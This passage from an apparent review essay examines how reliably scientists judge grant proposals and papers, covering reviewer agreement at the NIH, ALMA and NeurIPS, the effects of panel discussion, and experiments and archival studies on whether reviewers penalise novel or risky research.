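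By a rough calculation, the narrow range of quality among funded applications accounts for a little over a third of the drop in reliability from 0.34 to zero. The calculation assumes that quality and reviewer error follow bell curves, that reviewers are as precise as in the full NIH sample, and that the NIH funds the top 18% of applications by the average of three scores. New reviewers of the funded applications would then have a reliability of about 0.21. It would be about 0.10 if the NIH could pick the true top 18%, but the NIH can only pick by scores. Chance in a small sample could explain some of the remaining drop. But 0.21 is above the study's confidence interval, so reviewers may also be less precise about strong proposals.

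The Norwegian data show how a narrow range of scores can lower reliability. On a seven-point scale, reviewers at the Dam foundation typically scored 0.54 points away from the average for the application, while those at the Kavli Trust scored a full point away. Yet a single reviewer's reliability was lower at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because Dam's scores were bunched much more tightly overall. A narrow range may also explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European Union grant scheme, appears to be an exception in the literature. It reports very high agreement among reviewers, but it measured agreement by how many points apart their scores were. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree closely on that measure whether or not they can rank the proposals.

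The narrow range is still a practical problem for funders, because a funder that supports fewer than one application in ten has to choose among strong ones. In an earlier, shorter version of their argument, *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee accept that it matters whether reviewers can tell strong applications apart. They say existing data cannot settle this, because the NIH asks reviewers to place each application on a scale that runs from the best to the worst. Reviewers might separate the finalists better if a funder asked them to compare only those. Until someone tests that, a small difference in score between two strong proposals should carry very little weight.

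### What happens when panels discuss proposals

NIH panels meet after reviewers submit their first scores, so discussion could in principle resolve the disagreement. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues tested this by giving 25 cancer applications to four simulated panels of 8 to 12 reviewers each. The panel meetings were almost certainly the same ones as in the 2018 paper, so the two results are not independent. Each panel followed the NIH's usual procedure and dropped the weaker half of its applications before discussion.

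The coefficients below work much like reliability, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| | Assigned reviewers before discussion | Assigned reviewers after discussion | Whole panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

The members of each panel moved towards agreement, but different panels settled on different scores. Anyone who watched only one of these panels would have seen experts reach a clear consensus. Before the meetings, the four panels' average scores for one application, called "Abel" in the paper, ranged from 2.0 to 3.7. Afterwards, three panels gave it 20, 29 and 50, on a final scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). The fourth had dropped it without discussion.

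The videotapes partly show how this happened. The researchers found 71 moments when panel members explained or challenged a score. On an application called "Molloy", all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that this was a very high score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed their scores to 5. That panel's final score for Molloy was 50, while another panel's was 30.

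Small remarks like the chair's can set a standard that only one panel applies. The panel that marked Molloy down had the most lenient average of the four before discussion and the harshest afterwards, although the panels did not all discuss the same applications. A funder could correct for a panel that scored everything harshly, but not for one that disliked Abel in particular.

The fall in agreement between panels is probably smaller than the table suggests. The figure before discussion covers all 25 applications, while the later figures cover only those that passed the first screening, and a narrower range of scores lowers measured agreement by itself. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which is only borderline evidence that agreement fell. Even that comparison is biased toward showing a fall, because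 panels discussed only applications with good first scores, so those scores were bound to be close together.

Discussion seems to have produced consensus within each panel without making the result more reproducible. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion also failed to improve reliability there. At NeurIPS, discussion barely changed the correlation between committees. In Bast's small test at an algorithms conference, however, it did bring two committees closer.

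Some studies estimate that panel discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that people in a meeting may converge because they defer to a senior colleague or anchor on the first number they hear. When that happens, their agreement adds no information about the proposal.

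### Applicants who rank each other's proposals

ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, receives about seven times as many requests for observing time as it can grant. Until 2019, panels of six to eight astronomers read about 100 proposals each and met to discuss most of them. Since 2021, ALMA has used distributed review for most proposals. Each team that applies must supply a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals without any meeting. If the reviewer doesn't rank them, ALMA rejects the team's proposal.

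Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. They counted how often two reviewers who had assessed the same pair of proposals ranked them in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| | Same order |
|---|---|
| Distributed review | 56–57% |
| Panels before discussion | 56–57% |
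| Panels after discussion | 63–71% |

Reviewers working alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Under the distributed system, each proposal had ten reviewers, and 26% of proposals were ranked first of ten by one reviewer and last by another.

Using applicants as reviewers doesn't seem to explain the low agreement, since panel members agreed no better before they met. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain it either, because distributed review brought in students and junior researchers, yet agreement stayed between 55.7% and 56.9% for every combination of career stages. The comparison between panels and distributed review wasn't controlled, since ALMA started hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it switched to distributed review, and the proposals came from different years. Still, the figures for the two systems are so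 close that the similarity is unlikely to be chance.

The higher agreement after discussion has the same weakness as agreement within an NIH panel, because both astronomers in each pair had attended the same meeting. ALMA did not test whether a second panel would rank the proposals in the same order.

Distributed review can nevertheless produce a fairly dependable ranking. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers who put 56–57% of pairs of proposals in the same order have a correlation of about 0.2 between their scores. By the formula in the first section, averaging ten such reviewers gives a reliability of about 0.7. The ten astronomers disagree a great deal, but their scores are largely independent, so averaging cancels out much of the noise. Discussion brings reviewers closer to consensus but makes their scores less independent.

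### Proposals compared with finished papers

The full-range studies of grant review give results strikingly close to those from conferences.

| What reviewers judged | Reviewers averaged | Reliability, one reviewer | Reliability, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF proposals, 1970s | about 4 | 0.25–0.37 | 0.60–0.66 |
| NIH applications, 2014–2016 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 3 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
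| Four Norwegian funders, 2013–2024 | 3.5–4.7 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
| ALMA, distributed review | 10 | about 0.2 | about 0.7 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 3 or 4 | 0.26–0.32 | 0.59 |

The NSF and NeurIPS averages are correlations between two separate groups, and the ALMA figures are the conversions above.

Reviewers also disagree in physics, economics, medicine and astronomy, and they did so in the 1970s, so the disagreement at NeurIPS is not peculiar to machine learning or to overloaded conferences. More surprisingly, reviewers seem to agree about proposals nearly as well as they agree about finished work. This may be because paper reviewers are also forecasting when they judge how much a result will matter. Or proposals may vary more in quality than conference papers do, which would raise the agreement coefficient even if reviewers' judgments were noisier. These studies can't separate the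 two explanations.

The grant data also give little reason to expect better-qualified reviewers to agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although they had predicted that the specialists would disagree less. The specialists may have received harder applications, or they may know more about the disputes in their field. If they do know more, they could disagree more while judging better.

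Grant reviewers, like conference reviewers, agree most about weak work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is to be expected, because most scores on the scale count as a "no". Still, reviewers are least consistent about the applications most likely to be funded, which is why some people propose drawing lots among the strong ones. Mistakes about these applications may also do more harm than mistakes at a conference, because many rejected projects never happen, whereas an author can send a rejected paper elsewhere.

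None of these experiments sorted proposals by novelty. The closest evidence is a study of Australian grant reviews, cited by Erosheva and colleagues, in which reviewers agreed no more about originality than about overall merit, and sometimes less.

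## Experiments on unfamiliar and novel ideas

The repeated reviews at NeurIPS, the NSF and the NIH show how often reviewers disagree, but they did not include a comparison of novel and conventional work. A researcher has to control who judges what to find out whether unfamiliarity changes a judgement. Boudreau and colleagues did this in a real grant competition at a US medical school, and their study comes closest to a direct test on working scientists.

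### A grant competition run as an experiment

The school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease (disorders of the hormone system). The call named the disease area but did not mention existing research or methods, to avoid steering applicants towards established approaches. It asked for hypotheses rather than full research plans. The 12 best proposals would win $2,500 each and shape a second round with $1 million in research money. The school received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long.

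The researchers recruited 142 of the school's own scientists as reviewers. These scientists had published an average of 101 papers each. About a third had published on the disease, another third had a co-author who had, and the rest had no link to it. The researchers divided the proposals at random into ten blocks of 15 and gave each reviewer one block at random. That produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, with about 14 reviewers for each proposal. Reviewers worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They gave each proposal one score from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research.

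Random assignment is the design's main strength. Normally an editor or funder chooses the reviewers, so specialists may get the most difficult proposals, and a specialist's low score could reflect the proposal rather than the specialist. In this experiment, specialists and outsiders read the same proposals.

To measure intellectual distance, the researchers described each proposal by its keywords and each reviewer by the keywords on their own papers. They treated each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per keyword, and measured the angle between the two arrows. A small angle means the reviewer has worked on topics similar to the proposal's. They converted the distances to percentiles, from the 1st (closest) to the 100th (furthest), and did the same for novelty, which they measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed.

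### Reviewers close to the topic gave lower scores

Moving from the closest reviewer to the most distant raised a proposal's score by 1.1 points. In a stricter analysis that also adjusted for each reviewer's overall generosity, the difference was 0.86 points, with a margin of error of about 0.65. This is a large effect, because scores typically varied by 1.7 points after adjustment for the reviewer and the proposal. The effect grew steadily with distance and appeared in nearly all reviewers.

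A proposal that happens to go to specialists is therefore at a disadvantage. To illustrate this, Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals twice, once by the scores of the closest experts and once by the average score from all of each proposal's 14 reviewers. A proposal's position differed by 32 places on average, which is a lot given that two random rankings would differ by about 50. But some difference would arise from noise alone, because the first ranking used fewer reviewers, and the 32-place figure doesn't separate that noise from the effect of expertise.

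We can't tell from the experiment whether the specialists or the outsiders were right, because nobody knew the proposals' true quality. Boudreau and colleagues infer that specialists pick up subtle differences that outsiders miss, because removing some of the noise from the specialists' ranking moved it further from the outsiders' ranking, though only among the better proposals. This suggests that the two groups disagree systematically about the better proposals, but a mistake shared by the specialists could also explain that disagreement.

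Other studies have found that people favour work and ideas they already know. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of NIH panels which found that proposals were more likely to win funding if they cited a panel member's work. Those reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals openly, so personal ties may have played a part. In *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* (Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch, 2023), 210 employees of a carmaker rated ten product ideas and gave higher ratings to those they said they already knew. When they rated one of the ideas a second time, its average rating rose from 2.59 to 3.57 out of 5. This repeat test had no control group, but a laboratory experiment with 283 students, which varied familiarity at random, also found that people preferred familiar ideas.

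These results may not conflict, because being familiar with an idea is different from knowing its field. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before. A specialist may never have seen a particular proposal but may know several reasons why similar ones failed. On this reading, specialists are harsher because they know the field, while the carmaker's employees were responding to mere exposure.

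### The most novel proposals also scored lower

The researchers could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, which is part of the proposal, so they had to compare novel proposals with conventional ones and adjust statistically for other differences. They adjusted for each proposal's topic keywords, length, references and figures, and for its author's publications and citations. They had all this information only for applicants from the university itself, which left 689 of the 2,130 pairs.

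After these adjustments, a straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, but a straight line described the data poorly. Scores rose with novelty at first and then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers seem to have rewarded moderate novelty and marked down only the extreme cases.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), described the penalty as uniform. It estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty, a typical difference between proposals, lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. The difference between this finding and the later curve matters in practice, because a uniform penalty would discourage even small departures from existing work.

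The size of the penalty depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, which corresponds to a drop of about 0.3 points across the whole range of novelty. After adjustment, the drop was 2.7 points. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments all but rule out hidden differences between the proposals, partly because the adjustments explain almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate term for every proposal would.

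That seems too confident, because with about 14 reviewers per proposal, 689 pairs amount to only about 49 proposals. Each proposal had around 12 keywords, and a model with a separate term for each keyword can fit 49 proposals closely even if it adjusts for the wrong things. In the same model, each extra figure in a proposal lowers its score by 1.1 points, which is hard to believe. The evidence for some penalty on extreme novelty is worth taking seriously, but 2.7 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

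Even if the drop in scores for highly novel proposals were estimated perfectly, it might not be a bias. Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that these proposals really are worse on average. They argue that the scores should then also have varied more, since a few novel proposals would be excellent and many would fail, but the scores did not vary more. However, reviewers could be right about the average and still be unable to tell which few proposals will succeed, in which case their scores would not vary more either.

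### Noise, self-interest or limits of understanding

Boudreau and colleagues compare three kinds of explanation by what each predicts.

| Explanation | Effect of distance on the average score | Effect of novelty on the average score | Scatter in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| More noise about unfamiliar work | None | None | Grows |
| Reviewers' private interests | Up or down | Same direction as distance | No clear prediction |
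| Limits of understanding | Up | Down | No clear prediction |
| What the experiment found | Up | Down | No detectable change |

Noise does not explain these results, because average scores changed and their scatter did not grow. The estimates suggest that scores for the most novel proposals were at most about 12% more scattered than those for the least novel, although the true limit is probably higher because there were few proposals. A variant of the noise explanation is that people mark down anything uncertain. That fits the lower scores for more novel proposals, but reviewers gave higher scores to proposals on topics they knew less well.

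Private interest could lead reviewers to promote work close to their own, because it draws money and attention to their area, or to mark it down, because its author is a rival. Boudreau and colleagues argue that in either case reviewers should treat conventional work and nearby work the same, since both are "close" to them, but reviewers treated the two differently. The researchers also found no sign that the effect of distance varied with a reviewer's seniority or sex.

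A highly novel proposal close to a reviewer's own work would be the most obvious threat, since it could make the reviewer's research obsolete. The researchers found no extra penalty for that combination, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of a point or two, so this part of the case against self-interest is weak.

They prefer the third explanation, bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited knowledge and attention rely on mental shortcuts. On this account, a proposal's promise is usually easy to see but its flaws take expertise to find, so specialists notice more flaws and give lower scores. It also holds that experts misread and undervalue ideas beyond existing knowledge because they interpret them with mental models built for older problems. Psychologists call such models "brittle" because expert judgement can deteriorate sharply outside the area where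 it developed.

This explanation fits the results best, but its support comes mainly from ruling out alternatives. The experiment did not examine reviewers' reasoning or show that anyone had misread a proposal. The explanation uses one mechanism for distance and another for novelty, so matching the direction of both results is not a very demanding test. A reviewer might also understand a novel proposal perfectly well but mark it down because people dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate.

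### Flaws are easier to see than benefits

A competition for space-robot designs offers some direct evidence of how expertise affects the weight people give to novelty. For *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*, Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2023) worked with NASA to recruit 374 evaluators through an online freelancing site. Each evaluator rated the novelty, feasibility and overall quality of a randomly assigned subset of the 101 designs, for a total of 3,850 evaluations.

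Evaluators who knew robotics or aerospace judged feasibility more harshly than outsiders did. Those who knew only one of the two fields also gave feasibility nearly 30% more weight than outsiders when judging overall quality, and they tended to prefer less novel designs. People who knew both fields showed this preference less strongly, and their comments dealt more with how the whole system fitted together, while people who knew one field concentrated on individual components. An expert who understands only part of a design may see what could go wrong with that part without seeing what the whole design makes possible. The researchers did not assign expertise at random, so people with broad knowledge may have differed from the others in other ways.

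Grant reviewers also give a lot of weight to what might go wrong. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested 605 experienced reviewers with short summaries of an invented biomedical proposal, written like those a lead reviewer presents to an NIH panel. Every reviewer scored a summary with no weaknesses and one of three riskier versions. Either the investigator was inexperienced, the experimental plan was risky because a bad result in the first stage would stop the later stages, or both. All four versions described the idea's novelty and importance in the same way.

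Most reviewers gave the riskier version a worse score: 65% did so when the investigator was inexperienced, 79% when the plan was risky and 88% when both were true. Marking down a weak plan is reasonable, but reviewers' ratings of innovation also had less influence on the overall score when the proposal was risky.

Gallo and Schmaling suggest that this may be partly because the summaries described the danger in detail but the benefit only as high potential. Real proposals often have the same imbalance, because an applicant can say exactly which experiment might fail but can only guess what success would lead to. Scores for the risky versions also varied more, which is partly to be expected because scores for a nearly perfect proposal bunch up at the top of the scale. Only about one in 20 of the invited scientists took part, and they read a few hundred words rather than a full proposal.

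This experiment shows a penalty for risk rather than novelty. Novel proposals could still incur that penalty in practice if they tend to have less preliminary data or less tested methods. However, the 2012 analysis of the medical-school competition found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of its novelty penalty.

### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Reviewers at many funders see their colleagues' scores before they finalize their own. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of this practice in two real medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers, 97 proposals and 761 reviewer-proposal pairs. Proposals in the first competition described health problems that data analysis might help to solve. The second competition was for research on microbes in the human body, with awards of up to $50,000.

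Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", supposedly from other experts. The reviewer could then change the original score. The researchers had made up the other experts' scores, so these did not depend on the proposal's merits. In the first competition, the invented scores were always two or three points above or below the reviewer's own. In the second, the researchers randomly chose a low, middle or high range.

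Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised their own by only 0.45 points. In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores wrote more about the proposal itself and looked for weaknesses they had missed, while those who had seen higher or similar scores more often just said that they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others.

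Lower scores therefore influenced reviewers more, but the difference may be smaller than the main figures suggest. Reviewers who had already given a very high or very low score could often see invented scores on only one side of their own. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at the 430 cases in which the original score was near the middle and reviewers could have seen either higher or lower scores. In these cases, lower scores shifted reviewers' own scores by 0.63 points and higher ones by 0.56, a gap that could be due to chance. Other analyses of the same cases gave wider gaps, such as 0.66 against 0.50. The evidence that reviewers follow each other is much stronger than the evidence that they follow criticism more than praise.

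In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Reviewers lowered 40 of their scores in these cases, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only these cases, four of the ten original winners in the first competition lost their places, as did two of the five in the second. The scores for each proposal also moved closer together. Score changes like these are another way for a committee to reach agreement that a different committee would not share.

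Despite the paper's title, the experiment does not show that novel proposals are at a disadvantage. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky each proposal was or compare the effect on novel and conventional proposals. They argue that a process that gives criticism more weight will favour proposals with few weaknesses over those with large strengths and large weaknesses. That would hurt novel work if it tends to have more visible weaknesses or to divide reviewers more.

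### More disagreement about novel ideas

Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot ran five studies, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, to test whether people disagree more about novel ideas. One study used 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival, according to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*. Opinions varied more about unconventional films than about traditional ones, even though the audience included critics and people who worked in the industry.

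Another study used 1,088 business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. One group of participants rated the pitches for novelty. A different group then rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel pitches, and disagreed more about the novel ones. Because the groups were separate, the second group's opinion of a pitch could not affect whether it counted as novel.

Johnson and Proudfoot think people disagree about new ideas because they share fewer points of comparison for them. Most people can compare an ordinary romantic comedy with many others. But if a film is unlike any they know, one viewer may compare it to theatre and another to a documentary, and they will reach different verdicts. The researchers also found that people treat such disagreement as a bad sign and become less willing to support the idea. Johnson says people interpret the disagreement as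 risk, even though a new idea should be expected to get mixed reviews.

Together with the stronger pull of lower scores, this suggests that noise in reviewers' scores could lower the average for novel proposals. Suppose a conventional proposal gets three scores of 6 and a novel one gets 9, 6 and 3, so both average 6. The reviewers then see each other's scores. If the 9 falls by 0.76, the 3 rises by 0.45 and the 6 doesn't change, the novel proposal's average drops to 5.9. This penalty is small, but it could matter close to a funding line. A funder that also treats mixed scores as a warning would add a larger penalty. Some researchers have instead proposed rules that reward disagreement.

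These findings may not apply well to research. The raters were mostly not scientists, and they were not rating science. Besides films and pitches, they rated abstract art and unusual sandwiches, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*. Much of the disagreement about a film or a sandwich is about taste, but scientists in the same field have learned similar standards, which may give them shared points of comparison even for a new idea.

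The one direct comparison among scientists did not show the same pattern. Medical researchers' scores were no more scattered for novel proposals than for others. A study of journal submissions also found no extra disagreement over novel papers. Reviewers may already disagree so much about ordinary research that novelty adds little. In the medical-school competition, differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores. Alternatively, the keyword measure may have missed the kind of novelty that divides people.

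### What would settle the question

The three main experiments tested different links in the argument, and only one of them measured both novelty and scientists' judgements.

| | Medical-school competition | Invented scores | Films and pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Boudreau and colleagues | Lane and colleagues | Johnson and Proudfoot |
| Raters | Medical researchers | Medical researchers | Mostly not scientists |
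| What the researchers randomised | Which reviewer got which proposal | Which scores reviewers saw | Which pitches some participants rated |
| Lower average for novel work? | Yes, for the most novel fifth | Not tested | Lower support when people see disagreement |
| More scatter for novel work? | No | Not tested | Yes |

For research itself, the evidence leans towards reviewers scoring novel work lower rather than scoring it with more random error. But the evidence for this penalty comes from one competition and about 49 proposals, and the size of the penalty is very uncertain.

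A better experiment would vary novelty, much as Gallo and Schmaling varied risk. Researchers could write two versions of a proposal with the same question, preliminary data and plan. One version would say that the method is established in a neighbouring field, and the other that nobody has tried it. The researchers would randomly assign the versions to scientists whose own work is closer to or further from the topic, who would each read the full proposal and score it on their own. The experiment would need many proposals, so that the result did not depend on the peculiarities of a few.

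Such an experiment would be feasible, since it would need far fewer reviews than the 2,130 collected in the medical-school competition. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as they did there after adjustment, about 180 reviews of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point penalty. Detecting a 20% increase in the standard deviation would take about 240 reviews of each version.

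Reviewers should also give separate estimates of how likely a project is to succeed and how valuable success would be, because a single score mixes the two. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) describes a registered field experiment of this kind with 133 real proposals. Three reviewers of each proposal would use the funder's usual form. A fourth would list the project's possible outcomes and rate the value and likelihood of each before filling in the usual form. Multiplying each outcome's value by its likelihood and adding up the results gives an expected value to compare with ordinary scores. The design tests aversion to risk rather than to novelty. The new form also always goes to the last reviewer to join, who may differ from those who responded earlier.

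Even with two perfectly matched versions, a reviewer who marks down the untried method could be showing good judgement, because untried methods fail more often. To test this, a funder would have to choose some projects by lottery from across the range of scores and follow their results for years. If novel projects turned out better than conventional ones with the same score, reviewers had been undervaluing novelty, but if the two did equally well, the lower scores were fair.

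## How novel work has fared at journals and funders

The medical-school competition suggested that reviewers penalise extreme novelty, but it covered only 150 proposals at one school. Several teams have studied the records of journals and funders, which cover many thousands of real decisions, and their results conflict. In the largest study of journals, editors accepted novel papers more often than others. But a European funder created to back pioneering research was less likely to support scientists with a record of novel work.

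### Manuscripts at 49 journals

*Is novel research worth doing* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used review files for 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. Most earlier studies of journals covered only published papers, so they could not compare accepted work with rejected work.

The researchers used the journal-pair method, ordering the journal pairs in each paper's reference list from the most unusual to the most common. A paper's novelty score measures how unusual the pair one-tenth of the way down this ordering is, and its conventionality score measures how common the middle pair is. A paper can therefore score high on both. Suppose researchers rarely cite cell-biology and computer-vision journals together, and three papers each cite ten journals, so each paper has 45 pairs.

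| Journals the paper cites | Unusual pairs | Novelty | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cell biology | 0 of 45 | Low | High |
| 9 cell biology, 1 computer vision | 9 of 45 | High | High |
| 5 cell biology, 5 computer vision | 25 of 45 | High | Low |

The second paper might come from a biologist who borrowed one technique from computer vision, and the third from a team working halfway between the two fields.

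The journals' average acceptance rate was 32%. After adjustment for the journal, the number of authors and similar factors, they accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. They also accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* accepted less conventional papers more often.

Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of conservatism, which is true of their novelty score. But both gaps come from the same statistical model, so they can be added together. A paper like the third one, in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for conventionality, would gain 5.9 points for its novelty and lose 19.9 for its low conventionality. It would be 14 points less likely to be accepted than a paper with no unusual pairs. Papers that cited a wider range of journals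 for their length also did worse. On average, these journals seem to have favored an unusual element in otherwise familiar work.

### What reviewers and editors did

Editors first decide whether to send a manuscript to reviewers. They sent out the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the gap was 14.5 points. Reviewers showed no clear preference for novel work overall, though those at the physics journals recommended the most novel papers 5.8 points more often. Among papers with equally positive recommendations, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often, and at *Cell* 18 points more often.

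Most of the advantage for novel papers therefore seems to come from editors. But the adjustment for reviewers' recommendations is crude, because it counts "accept" and "major revisions" as equally positive. If reviewers wrote more favorable reports on novel papers, an editor who followed those reports would appear to favor novelty independently.

Reviewers were no more likely to disagree about novel papers than about others, as in the medical-school competition. This measure of disagreement is also crude, because it counts only cases where one reviewer recommends rejection and another does not.

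The many rejected papers missing from the data are a more serious problem. The researchers generally needed a published version to calculate novelty, and they could not find one for 46% of *Cell*'s rejected manuscripts. For example, a journal might receive 1,000 novel and 1,000 ordinary papers and accept 200 of each. If 60% of the rejected ordinary papers later appeared in print but only 50% of the rejected novel ones did, the researchers would see acceptance rates of 29% for ordinary papers and 33% for novel ones. Novel papers would seem to have a four-point advantage even though the journal had no preference.

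Teplitskiy and colleagues think severe bias is unlikely. They had both the submitted and the published versions of 2,778 *Cell* submissions. The novelty scores of the two versions correlated at 0.75, and novelty at submission still predicted acceptance. Revisions therefore did not create the result, but this sample appears to leave out the same untraced papers. Missing papers could plausibly account for a gap of six points, while the gap at *Cell* would require a much bigger difference in how many papers reached print.

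### Less prominent journals and late citations

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured the novelty of 661,643 research articles from 2001. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. By this measure, 89% of the articles had no novelty. The researchers called an article "highly novel" if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

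One such paper showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. The paper cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 possible pairs of those journals were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The discovery led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than the journals that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive. The gap appears only after adjusting for field and other differences, and the unadjusted averages were higher for novel papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that novel papers face obstacles at leading journals, but they knew only where papers were published, so they can't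 tell whether leading journals rejected the novel ones or never received them.

Highly novel papers also took longer to be recognized. They were less likely than other papers to be top cited in the first couple of years, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Over 15 years, they had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% for citations, but were also more likely to end up among the least cited. The extra citations came from other fields. In their own field, highly novel papers were less likely to be top cited for the first seven years and never gained a clear advantage. This is worrying for peer review because editors usually pick reviewers from a paper's own field.

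Other evidence on journals is mixed. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) measured the novelty of about 170,000 NSF and NIH grants from the text of their summaries. The most novel tenth were about six percentage points more likely than other grants to produce work in top-tier journals. All of these projects had already won funding, so they may have been unusually strong. *Higher novelty longer handling process evidence from 700 thousand of publications* (Information Matters, 2022) suggests that novel papers may spend longer in review, but a slow review could mean that reviewers resisted the paper or that they took care over it.

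### Risky grants and their renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk at the NIH using 103,164 funding periods of its standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. When a grant ends, the scientist can compete for another period, and about 45% of these grants were renewed. They measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it produced.

| Measure | A grant scores high if | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth minus safest tenth |
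|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Some of its papers are cited heavily and others hardly at all | −9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later work cites one of its papers but not that paper's own sources | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | It combines topics in ways that are new for the investigator | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | It combines topics in ways that others funded through the same panel do not | −4.0 points |

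The result on each measure could have other explanations. A grant with extreme outcomes has by definition produced some little-cited papers, which reviewers may have thought weak. A scientist who has pivoted may not want to renew the old grant, and one who never applied appears in the data as not renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most scientists do apply, and stress that their results are associations rather than proof of cause. Still, the results on four rather different measures are all in the same direction.

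In the same data, novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it.

On most of the measures, the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Azoulay and Greenblatt see this as a sign that the penalty is excessive, because they think a panel should be more willing to take a chance when it knows little about a scientist's potential. But a panel often can't tell a bold project that failed from a poor one. It could reasonably penalize risk more in new investigators, because they lack the earlier successes that suggest an established scientist's failure was bad luck.

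Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. Risky projects may have had to meet a higher standard to be renewed. But the same pattern could arise under a single standard if risky projects vary more in quality, because those that meet the standard would then tend to exceed it by more.

### The European Research Council

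The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research, and the council reminds its panels of this mission. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed 8,717 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They had no access to the proposals, so they checked whether each applicant had, in the previous five years, published a paper in the top 1% for novelty, using the same measure as Wang and colleagues. About 14% had.

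These applicants won funding at close to the same rate as everyone else, even though they were more likely to have highly cited papers, which should have raised their success rate above average. A penalty for novelty appeared only after adjustment for the applicant's number of papers, highly cited papers, field, country and other factors. Roughly converted, the estimate means that an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance of funding would have about a 7% chance with a highly novel paper on their record. A highly cited paper would instead raise the 10% chance to about 20%.

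In their main estimates, Veugelers and colleagues report a larger penalty for early-career applicants (−0.21, standard error 0.06) than for established scientists (−0.17, standard error 0.07), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A later version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), also reports a greater penalty for applicants outside top institutions. Its title replaces "risky" with "novel", which describes the measure better.

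One ERC panel member warned applicants, "Don't be fooled by the ERC adage 'high risk, high gain'", and told them not to forget feasibility. The ERC's experience suggests that a bold mission statement may not be enough to change what reviewers choose.

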